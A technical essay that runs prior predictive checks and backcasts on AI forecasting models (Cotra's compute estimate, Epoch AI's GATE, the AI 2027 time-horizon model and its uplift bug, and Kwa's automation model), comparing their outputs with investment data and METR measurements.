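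MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a different method and gets a far higher rate. It fits a line to models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any before them. The fit implies that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This estimate includes improvements made after the main phase of training, which the 3-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023 mostly leaves out. It also measures progress in matching capabilities that already exist, and some developers may have saved compute by training their models on the outputs of larger ones.

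A forecast like Cotra's depends on how fast algorithms bring new capabilities within reach, which neither method measures directly. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, covering the twelve orders of magnitude would take 10 to 12 years with algorithmic gains of 2.8- to 4-fold a year, and 5 to 7 years with gains of 16- to 60-fold. A forecaster who enters a narrow distribution around 3 is therefore assuming that the lower range applies, and should run the check against both ranges.

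## Spending and economic growth: the GATE model

Cotra's model took the growth of spending on AI as an input. Epoch AI's 2025 Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) instead calculates how much the world ought to invest in AI each year. Companies report what they spend, so a prior predictive check can compare the model's output with actual investment. A mismatch is harder to interpret, however, because actual investment may not be optimal.

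### How the model works

*GATE* (2025) describes a loop in which investment in AI chips, and in research that improves chips and algorithms, increases the supply of effective compute. Effective compute automates labour, automation raises output, and the extra output funds more investment.

The automation step treats all the work in the economy as a range of tasks in order of difficulty. AI can already do 10 percent of them when the simulation starts in 2025. Once the largest training run is big enough, the share rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and it reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5 operations, a figure that comes from Cotra's report. AI systems then work on the automated tasks as "digital workers", each equivalent to one person. Total labour is

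$$T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,\rho}\, di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where Tᵢ is the number of human and digital workers on task i. The parameter ρ is −0.65 by default, and a negative value means that a shortage of workers on some tasks limits the value of all the others. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks with unlimited digital workers, and people move to the tasks that remain. Total labour then grows by a factor of (1 − f)^(−2.54), which is 2.5 when f is 30 percent, 10 at 60 percent and about 345 at 90 percent.

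A *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy, divides output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner maximises people's satisfaction from consumption over all future years and by default knows exactly how much compute each task requires.

Such a planner has good reason to invest heavily. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) points out that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI under full automation. Suppose investing an extra $25 trillion now would bring full automation in ten years instead of eleven, and that the extra year of full automation is worth the whole $50 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that gain is worth about $31 trillion today, which is more than the $25 trillion invested.

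### The default run and the record

With default inputs, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output, and output grows by 23 percent in 2027. The investment figure looks wrong even before comparing it with company accounts, because it would take up nearly all of the world's gross saving, which the technical paper puts at around 27 percent of output.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from regulatory filings. The five companies spent $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. For 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals the October plans of the first four at $720–740 billion. Oracle's forecast of $65 billion brings the total to about $800 billion.

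| | AI investment | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE for 2025, default | $25 trillion | 24% |
| GATE for 2025, with two of the optional mechanisms described below | about $16 trillion | 15% |
| Five companies, 2025 | $0.38 trillion | 0.4% |
| Five companies, 2026 (planned) | about $0.8 trillion | 0.7% |

The record is imperfect. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, warns that these companies' capital spending includes things unrelated to AI and leaves out data centres they lease from others. Wachter and Wachter count another $38 billion in 2025 from five smaller firms. GATE's investment also includes research, which comes to about $105 billion a year in the technical paper's starting estimates. Adding these two amounts to the record still leaves GATE's figure almost 50 times too high. If one standard deviation of error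 in the record is a factor of 2, the gap is more than five standard deviations.

The growth figure is for a future year, but forecasters expect much slower growth. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecasts world growth of 3.0 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) puts the 2026 forecast at 3.1 percent as of October. AI spending is already raising measured output, since building data centres counts towards it, but GATE's growth comes from automated labour. Soto and colleagues find little sign of growth from that source so far. Productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but its trend has changed little in any group of industries.

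The model's failure on growth adds little evidence against it beyond its failure on investment, because an economy that invests 60 times too much in AI will also automate too fast.

### A single draw

GATE's defaults come from published evidence and expert opinion. For most inputs, the paper gives a range rather than a probability distribution. The default run uses one value of each input, so it amounts to a single draw, and if it fails, other plausible inputs might still do better. Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results are conditional on their assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

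The online version also offers sets of inputs at their 5th or 95th percentiles, but these don't produce the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. If just five inputs are independent, the chance that all five exceed their 95th percentiles is about 1 in 3 million. Anyone running a full check should confirm the defaults in the software, because the paper sometimes gives two values for the same input, such as $5 billion and $10 billion for yearly spending on software research.

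### Three mechanisms to tame the results

Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, call the growth it predicts under default settings "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. While developing the model, the team looked for missing factors that would slow growth and added three as options that are off by default.

The *R&D wedge* accounts for a company capturing only part of the benefit of its research, because others can learn from it. The planner then sees a lower return on research than society gets. *Investor uncertainty* replaces the planner's perfect knowledge with several possible futures, in some of which automation stalls before it is complete. The planner learns which future is true only as AI systems improve. *Labour reallocation frictions* keep people from moving to other tasks when AI automates theirs. In the earlier example,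 automating 30 percent of tasks would then multiply total labour by 1.7 instead of 2.5.

The technical paper singled out research spillovers as a possible source of "substantial upward bias". When Potlogea and Ho switched on the R&D wedge, however, investment in 2025 barely changed, probably because the wedge applies to research and not to buying chips. They then added uncertainty, with a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Together, the two mechanisms lowered investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, a reduction by a factor of 1.6. Matching the companies' spending would require a factor of about 66.

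Growth also stays high. In the default version, it can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. With all three mechanisms turned on, it is still 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century.

Potlogea and Ho left the three mechanisms out of the default version because they worried that adding obstacles until the results looked normal would be "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". The worry is justified, because a modeller who stops adding obstacles when growth falls to 3 percent has chosen that result in advance. But the default isn't neutral without them, because it assumes that investors have perfect foresight and that displaced workers change jobs without difficulty, and there is direct evidence against both. A mechanism supported by independent evidence belongs in the model whether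 or not it makes the results look more normal.

### Inputs, equations or behaviour

A model like GATE can conflict with the record because its inputs are wrong, because its equations misdescribe technology or the economy, or because people don't do what the model's planner would do. The conflict can also come from a numerical error, since the software searches for the best plan and can miss it. Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results jump, which is a sensible first step.

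An analyst can test the inputs by sampling them across their ranges. If some draws bring modeled investment close to the historical record, the defaults may be at fault. The full-automation requirement alone ranges from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, and the higher figure would give the planner less reason to invest early. However, the revisions that improved the compute forecasts would probably move modeled investment further from the record. GATE starts with algorithms improving about 2-fold a year, while the usual estimate is 3-fold. Crox's lower compute requirement for AGI, 2 × 10³² operations, is below GATE's entire range. Adopting either value would bring automation closer and give the planner more reason to invest now. Since these better inputs would probably increase the mismatch, its cause is likely to lie elsewhere.

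To test the equations, the analyst must replace the planner's investment decision with the investment that companies actually made, then calculate how much automation and growth follow. If growth is still far too high, the equations or the remaining inputs are wrong. In a review published by Epoch AI, an economist identifies the fixed value of ρ as one possible error, because how people and AI complement each other will probably change as AI improves. The comparison should use only the growth that AI causes, because GATE leaves out productivity growth from other sources. Without AI, its economy would eventually grow only as fast as the labour force, at 0.25 percent a year. If the comparison used total growth, an overestimate of the growth from AI could offset the missing growth and make the total look right.

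If the model does well with the recorded investment, the planner is the remaining likely source of error. The review notes that, apart from research spillovers, a planner's choice matches the market's if markets are sufficiently complete, which roughly means that people can trade and insure against everything that matters to them. Real companies don't operate in such markets. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Amazon spends less than 1 percent of what the planner would. The planner doesn't have to persuade lenders, and it controls every chip. Under the model's default settings, the world's AI chips can perform 10²⁸ effective operations a year, 200 times the size of the largest training run at the start of 2025, and the planner may use them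 all for a single run.

According to the review, companies competing for a monopoly may also invest more than is good for society, and they don't bear all the risks AI creates. A planner who counted those risks might invest less than companies do now.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI could do. They also say that they can't identify the gap's main cause and that investors may see flaws in the model that its designers have missed. They could be right about underinvestment, but the gap alone is weak evidence for it, because a model that exaggerates the benefits of AI would produce the same gap. The case would be stronger if GATE could reproduce recent automation and growth from actual spending. The doubling of investment between 2025 and 2026 is also inconclusive, because companies might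 be correcting a shortfall or overbuilding.

Switching on one mechanism at a time helps narrow down the cause, as it did with the R&D wedge. But mechanisms can interact, so the effect of each can depend on which others are already on. Potlogea and Ho report the effect of uncertainty on investment only with the wedge on, so its effect without the wedge is unknown. Three on–off mechanisms have only eight combinations, so it is practical to run them all.

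### What investors would have to believe

An analyst can also run the test in reverse, looking for beliefs that would make actual spending the best choice. In GATE, the analyst could lower the planner's probability of full automation until investment falls to 0.4 percent of output. If that happens at a probability of 10 percent, ordinary doubt could explain the gap. If investment stays far above actual spending even at a probability near zero, doubt about full automation isn't enough to explain the gap, and the analyst has to look at the other assumptions.

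Wachter and Wachter apply this reasoning to a simpler model, in which AI companies respond to a sudden jump in productivity. Suppose the companies have capital K and replace 30 percent of it each year, GATE's rate for chips. Before the jump, they invest 0.3K. If productivity rises by a factor of b, the most profitable amount of capital rises to bK, and reaching it in one year takes an investment of bK − 0.7K. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies' spending will rise from $155 billion in 2022 to $1,090 billion in 2027, a factor of 7:

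$$\frac{b - 0.7}{0.3} = 7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = 2.8$$

Their own calibration gives 2.7. Without further jumps, this would add a total of about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, far less than GATE's 23 percent in a single year. Companies are therefore spending as if they expect AI to become much more productive, but they don't need to expect anything like GATE's default future. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cautions that these expectations may be wrong, and that the calculation overstates them if companies are overbuilding or spending to shut out rivals.

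Interest rates allow a similar test. GATE's developers hope to add market prices to the model because prices reflect expectations, so they can expose a problem years before the predicted growth is due. GATE doesn't report an interest rate, but the planner's preferences imply one. In a standard growth model, the real interest rate r, meaning the rate after inflation, is

$$r = \beta + \eta g$$

where β is the rate at which people discount the future, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and g is the growth of consumption per person. With GATE's defaults of 5 percent for β and 1.45 for η, consumption growth of 20 percent a year implies a real interest rate of 34 percent. No rich country's government pays anything close to that, so lenders evidently don't expect such growth soon, or the formula describes them badly. The formula already has trouble with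 ordinary growth. At 2 percent a year it gives a rate of 7.9 percent, so part of the mismatch comes from GATE's preference inputs and has nothing to do with AI.

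## Benchmark trends: the AI 2027 time-horizon model

Cotra's model and GATE estimate how much compute a very capable AI system would need. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* instead extends a trend in what AI systems can already do, as measured by METR's time horizons. A prior predictive check can therefore compare the model's output directly with METR's record.

### How METR measures a time horizon

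METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system it fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against task length. The length at which the curve falls to 80 percent is the system's 80 percent time horizon. The 50 percent horizon is about four times longer, according to titotal, so a forecast of one can't be checked against the other.

When the AI 2027 model came out in April 2025, the record covered 11 systems. The latest in the model's data was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and every 4 months after that.

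Kokotajlo points out in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post that the people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. Because of the way METR fits the curve, a system can also get better at some tasks and end up with a shorter measured horizon. Kokotajlo guesses that neither problem matters much in practice.

### From a trend to a date

The model forecasts the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its two main forecasters each chose the time horizon they thought an AI would need to reach this level. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Eli Lifland chose 10 years.

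In each draw, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and grows until it reaches the threshold. The forecasters gave a probability of 45 to 50 percent to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and 40 to 45 percent to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They gave the remaining 10 percent to growth that slows down. The model then shortens the time to the threshold to account for *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools speed up research.

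No past observation can test the threshold, because no system has come near it. Its effect on the forecast depends on the shape of the curve. If we count 2,000 working hours a year and ignore uplift, raising the threshold from 1.5 months to 10 years adds 28 months to the median exponential forecast but only 8 months to the superexponential one.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential curve has three inputs: the starting horizon H₀, the length T₀ of the first doubling, and the fraction α by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The first *n* doublings take

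$$t = T_0 + T_0(1-\alpha) + \dots + T_0(1-\alpha)^{n-1} = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

Solving for *n* and substituting it into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives the horizon at time *t*:

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The model used an α of 0.1 and a median T₀ of 4.5 months. With these values, the exponent is −6.58 and the horizon becomes infinite after T₀/α, or 45 months. At any point before then, the next doubling takes a tenth of the remaining time.

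In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that this curve gives a complex number for the horizon in 2030, because the term in brackets is negative after 45 months. That does not affect the forecast, since the model stops using the curve once the horizon reaches the threshold. But the curve behaves strangely before then too. In a later comment, titotal calculated that the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Compute, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the model accounts for uplift separately, so it is unclear what would cause such a jump.

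### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The starting horizon has no effect on when such a curve becomes infinite. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, demonstrated this by running the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The two results come from different draws. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. In an exponential draw with a 4.5-month doubling time, they add more than 13 years before uplift. In a superexponential draw, they still have to fit into the same 45 months.

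The AI Futures Project replied that the doubling time should depend on the horizon, not the date, as in the rule described earlier. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would then take 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after 163 years. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but the published program did not apply the rule. It treated the starting horizon and the doubling time as separate inputs, so changing one without the other produced a nonsensical forecast.

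The original model also used the same starting horizon and α in every draw. The forecasters thought uncertainty about the starting horizon would make little difference. Uncertainty about α matters much more, and Lifland added it in an update the following month.

### Running the curve backward

Without uplift, the superexponential curve gives a horizon of 1.7 seconds six years before the start:

$$15\ \text{min} \times \left(1 + \frac{0.1 \times 72}{4.5}\right)^{-6.58} \approx 1.7\ \text{s}$$

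An exponential curve with the same 4.5-month doubling time gives 0.014 seconds.

GPT-3, which came out 57 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80 percent horizon of 2 seconds in METR's data. For that date, the superexponential curve gives about 4 seconds and the exponential curve gives 0.14 seconds, which is 14 times too low. For GPT-3.5, released roughly three years before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the superexponential curve gives 19 seconds, compared with 8 in METR's data. The superexponential curve is therefore too high by a factor of 2 to 2.5 for both systems. With the earlier tolerance, in which two standard deviations are a factor of 7, the superexponential curve passes and the exponential curve fails.

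The forecasters distrust these early measurements, and the AI 2027 website's chart left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. titotal objected that a cutoff between 2 and 8 seconds is hard to justify, especially when including the missing points would make the curve look worse.

These curves also use only the median doubling time. A full check draws from the whole input distribution, which has an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 9 months. If that distribution is lognormal, about a quarter of exponential draws put GPT-3's horizon at or above the recorded 2 seconds, so the recorded value is not far out in the tail. But more than half of them put the horizon over 7 times too low. Those draws have the shortest doubling times and give the earliest arrival dates of the exponential draws. About two-thirds of superexponential draws fall within a factor of 7 of the recorded value.

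The exponential curve may forecast well despite its poor fit to past data. If progress sped up in 2024 and will continue at the new rate, a backcast at that rate should not match the data from before 2024. The AI Futures Project made this argument but was unsure whether the faster rate would last. By December 2025, it had raised its median doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6 months.

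### Research that ran at 0.6 times normal speed

The fault that titotal found was in the uplift. The model sets uplift to about 1.1 at the start, so research goes 10 percent faster than it would without AI tools. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 8.5. Let *x* be the fraction of the necessary progress that has taken place, so *x* is 0 at the start, 1 when the superhuman coder arrives, and negative in the past. The published program calculated uplift as

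$$u(x) = 1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x}$$

The model applies this uplift only to research on algorithms, then averages it with the growth of compute, which stays at 1, to get the overall speed of progress.

The formula allows uplift to fall below 1 in the past. In titotal's backcast, which used Jurkovic's inputs, the speed was about 0.6 in 2022 and about 1.1 at the start. Yet Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster between 2022 and 2024. The critique puts the backcast's speedup since 2022 at 66 percent, but dividing 1.1 by 0.6 gives 83 percent. Both figures are well above Jurkovic's range.

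Fixing this required changing the formula rather than its inputs. titotal calculated that for the formula to give 1.0 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start, uplift would have to be only 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrives, and the forecasters expected far more than that.

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered within days. They thanked titotal for finding several other mistakes and paid a $500 reward. They wrote that they had not had the chance to examine the uplift criticism in depth, and that the model's speedup seemed intuitively reasonable.

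A commenter on titotal's blog objected to the backcast, arguing that people would have worked without AI tools that slowed them down, so the real uplift could never have been below 1. This is true, but it is a reason to reject the formula, which had no such minimum and also generated the model's forecast. Another proposal in the discussion was to treat progress as the sum of a human part and an AI part, with only the AI part growing exponentially. In a backcast, the AI part then shrinks towards zero and the human part remains.

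In December, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had meant to program something very similar:

$$u(x) = 1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{x}$$

Here the 1 is the human contribution, and the rest is what AI adds. The two formulas agree at the start and at the end, but nowhere else:

| Point in the simulation | Published uplift | Intended uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance before the start (*x* = −0.5) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
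| Start (*x* = 0) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway to a superhuman coder (*x* = 0.5) | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder (*x* = 1) | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The same error made modeled progress too slow in the past and too fast in the near future, so correcting it moved the forecast later. Checking the forecast alone would not have revealed the error, because 3.06 is not obviously wrong and there were no future data to compare it with.

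To test the new formula, the AI Futures Project collected estimates of past uplift from six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, before looking at the backcast. The estimates roughly matched the backcast. Since nobody had measured past uplift, this shows that the model is consistent with its makers' beliefs, but not that those beliefs are right.

### Two errors that hid each other

The bug also changed which curve appeared to fit METR's record. The figures below show the time horizon that each version of the model implies for GPT-3's release date, when METR's figure is 2 seconds. They use Lifland's median uplifts, with 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate between the start and a superhuman coder.

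| Curve | Without uplift | Published uplift | Intended uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 4 s | 10 s | 4 s |
| Exponential | 0.14 s | 1.1 s | 0.12 s |

With the published formula, the exponential curve looks good and the superexponential curve looks poor. A doubling time of 4.5 months makes progress before 2024 too fast, but the formula makes it too slow. The formula produces only about 44 months' worth of progress in the 57 months between the two systems, so the two errors nearly cancel. When the formula is corrected, the error from the short doubling time becomes visible.

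The AI Futures Project saw the same reversal in its own plots and attributes the superexponential curve's good fit after the correction largely to luck. A forecaster who checked only the exponential curve's time horizons would have accepted a model with two faults. Checking past uplift as well would have exposed one fault, and correcting it would have revealed the other.

The critics titotal and Peter Johnson found other problems that needed correcting besides uplift, and the forecasters made a few improvements of their own. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

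### The version the forecasters preferred

The forecasters put more trust in a second version of the model, which added several steps. It starts with a forecast of when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. The published description includes a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the program never uses the curve. The forecasters entered the date themselves, and Lifland says the fit informed their choice.

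From that date, the model extends time horizons as before, with new values for the horizon and the doubling time. Lifland's median estimates put the date about 1.8 years away, with a horizon of roughly 2.5 hours and a doubling time of 3 months. Growing from 15 minutes to 2.5 hours in 1.8 years means doubling every 6.5 months, so the horizon would have to start growing about twice as fast once AI systems matched the best humans on RE-Bench, a sudden change that nobody had argued for. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out.

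### Should doublings get easier?

The backcast slightly favours a superexponential curve over an exponential one with the same recent doubling time. But the AI Futures Project considers the record weak evidence on this question and relies mainly on two other arguments.

The first argument for faster-than-exponential growth comes from METR. If an AI system can do everything that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80 percent, its success rate stays at or above 80 percent at every task length, so its time horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such a system, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

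titotal replied that an infinite horizon would mean doing a task that takes a human forever. The disagreement is partly about what a horizon measures. If it measures difficulty, there will always be harder tasks. If it compares AI with people, as METR's does, the AI only has to keep up with them on every task they can do. Lifland imagines human coders working 100 times faster than normal. If a coder has a 2 percent chance of success on a very long task and can recognise a correct solution, 100 independent attempts succeed 87 percent of the time. Even so, the argument shows only that the curve must bend eventually. It does not say when, or whether each doubling should take 10 percent less time.

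The second argument is that doubling task length should get easier as tasks get longer, because it requires fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require new specialist knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more of the same planning and error correction. titotal doubts that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones.

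Lifland tried to put numbers on this intuition without first working out what they would mean for the curve. The comparison between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, while the comparison between weeks and years implied 0.7. One constant factor can't represent both, and the early record covers only tasks of seconds to minutes.

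Lifland's May 2025 update made the curve even harder to test with a backcast. It assumed about a 90 percent chance that growth becomes superexponential at some point, but in most of those draws the horizon grows exponentially until it reaches a randomly chosen length. The past part of such a draw is an ordinary exponential, so the historical record can't be used to check the later shift to superexponential growth. Lifland delayed the shift because, in his view, the argument from skills is stronger for long tasks. That is sensible, but it leaves the most influential part of the curve to judgment alone.

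### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with the AI Futures Model. The new model still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but based on effective compute instead of calendar time, so the horizon grows more slowly if compute growth or research slows down. Its main milestone is an *automated coder*, which can replace a company's entire coding staff.

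With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New input values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speedup of research before a superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
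| Experiments limited by compute as well as staff | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting and revising the uplift formula, and the rest comes from accounting for diminishing returns. The old model implicitly assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever, even though further improvements get harder to find.

A backcast could have revealed the uplift bug but probably not the other mistake, because AI tools had sped up past research too little for diminishing returns to show. Most of the five years came from better reasoning about the future rather than new measurements.

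Lifland's median date for an automated coder was late 2030 in the new model, and mid-2032 after adjusting for things the model leaves out, such as a shortage of training data and undiscovered mistakes. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the old model and was later glad to have done so.

### One factor that still moves the date by years

The new model's *doubling difficulty growth factor*, d, corresponds to 1 − α in the old curve, but now it is the ratio of the effective compute needed for each doubling to that needed for the previous one. The AI Futures Project's median for d is 0.92, and a value of 1 gives exponential growth.

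Kokotajlo set d to 1, which makes growth exponential, and this delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Vasco Grilo made the same change on the model's website and reported in a comment on the critique that the date moved to 2042. The effect of d therefore depends heavily on the other inputs.

The backcast can't settle the value of d, because a different doubling time can compensate for it. Suppose that effective compute grows steadily, so the old formula still applies, and require the curve to pass through both GPT-3's 2 seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. For each d, this leaves only one possible doubling time:

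| d | Doubling time in early 2025 | Time from 15 minutes to one year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 months | 84 months |
| 0.92 | 4.2 months | 35 months |
| 0.9 | 3.7 months | 28 months |
| 0.7 | 0.8 months | 2.5 months |

The AI Futures Project rejected 0.7 because nobody has observed horizons doubling every three and a half weeks, as they do in the last row. The other three rows have doubling times within the range that METR has measured over different periods, but their dates for reaching a one-year horizon differ widely (early 2032, early 2028 and mid-2027). titotal found a similar problem when fitting different curves to the same data.

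### What the newer data can decide

In January 2026, titotal wrote that METR's exponential forecast had held up for nearly a year, while AI 2027's superexponential forecast had not. A year is long enough to test how fast horizons are growing, since over ten months they grow 2.7-fold if they double every 7 months and 4.7-fold if they double every 4.5 months. But as the earlier ten-month example showed, it is barely enough to test whether growth is exponential or superexponential. Slower growth than the AI 2027 model predicted is therefore evidence against its short doubling time, but only weak evidence about whether later doublings will get easier.

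Other measures point towards faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

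That supports a faster recent pace but doesn't show that the pace will keep increasing. A new kind of model can raise the growth rate once, after which growth is exponential again. Kokotajlo suspects the faster pace is temporary, partly because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones for which the argument about infinite horizons gives no reason to expect superexponential growth.

METR may not be able to extend its record long enough to show whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. To measure longer horizons, it has to create longer tasks and pay people to complete them, which costs more as the tasks get longer. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up by 2027, just when the difference between the two curves should become visible. He would rather extrapolate coding uplift, if anyone had measured it well every six months for the past few years.

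## Automation of AI research: implied speed-ups in past years

The AI 2027 model failed its backcast because its uplift formula implied that AI tools had once slowed research down. Thomas Kwa's later model, published in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, can't fail in that way because its speed-up never falls below 1. Kwa writes that testing the model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little AI research before 2025. But that low level of automation is itself an observation, so one can check whether the model's inputs reproduce it.

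### Eight parameters

Kwa's starting point was the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One of them, the doubling difficulty growth factor, could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model drops time horizons and works directly with software efficiency S, staff L and compute C:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad \frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{CS}{E}\right)^{v}$$

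The automation fraction f is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do. People work only on the other tasks, so they finish them 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half of the tasks therefore doubles the effective workforce, however fast the AI is. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

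| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Staff | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing |

Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses" and draws the uncertain ones independently from triangular distributions, which rise linearly to a peak and then fall linearly to zero. Going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes 4.5 times as much effective compute at the low end of the range for 1/v and 67 times as much at the high end.

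The median date for 99 percent automation is late 2032 in one passage of the post and mid-2032 in another. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, high values of β and 1/v delay that date the most, and the other inputs have modest effects.

### Running the automation fraction backward

Kwa did not make the following calculation. The speed-up 1/(1 − f) equals 1 + f/(1 − f), so by the second equation the speed-up minus one is proportional to effective compute raised to the power v. If effective compute grew in earlier years at its January 2026 rate of 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, the speed-up minus one shrinks by a factor of 13^v for each year into the past. That factor is 1.8 when 1/v is 4.2 and 5.5 when 1/v is 1.5.

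| f in January 2026 | 1/v | Speed-up, January 2025 | January 2024 | January 2023 | Years from 2026 to 99% at constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.375 | 2.85 | 1.24 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 9.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 3.3 |

The first row looks doubtful. It implies that AI did 35 percent of AI research tasks in January 2025 and 14 percent in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. Those shares are hard to reconcile with Kwa's own remark that automation was minimal before 2025. The discrepancy would be larger if past software efficiency had grown more slowly: at the usual estimate of 3-fold a year, the first row would give speed-ups of 1.61 for 2025 and 1.23 for 2023.

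The second and fourth rows give the same speed-up for January 2025, but one reaches 99 percent automation in under three years and the other in more than nine. A single past value constrains only a combination of f and v, so separating them requires a second date. In January 2023, the two rows differ by 4 percentage points, which is far too little to measure.

A forecaster could set a ceiling on the January 2025 speed-up and drop every draw above it. If both triangular distributions peak at the middle of their ranges, the result is roughly this:

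| Highest speed-up allowed for January 2025 | Draws that survive | Median years to 99% at constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 5.7 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 5.5 |
| 1.2 | 29% | 4.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.5% | 3.7 |

The dates are earlier than Kwa's because this shortcut leaves out the slowdown in compute after 2029 and the growing difficulty of research, so only the direction of the change matters. Evidence that AI helped little in the past makes the forecast earlier, because the present value of f has to stay between 0.25 and 0.5. The less AI did in 2025, the more steeply automation must have risen to reach that range.

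Doubting the present value instead has the opposite effect. With f at 0.1 in January 2026 and 1/v at 2.85, the 99 percent mark comes almost two years later than in the middle row. Someone who thinks AI barely helped in early 2025 has to judge whether it now helps much more or still barely helps, and can't use the backcast to decide.

### Software with zero efficiency

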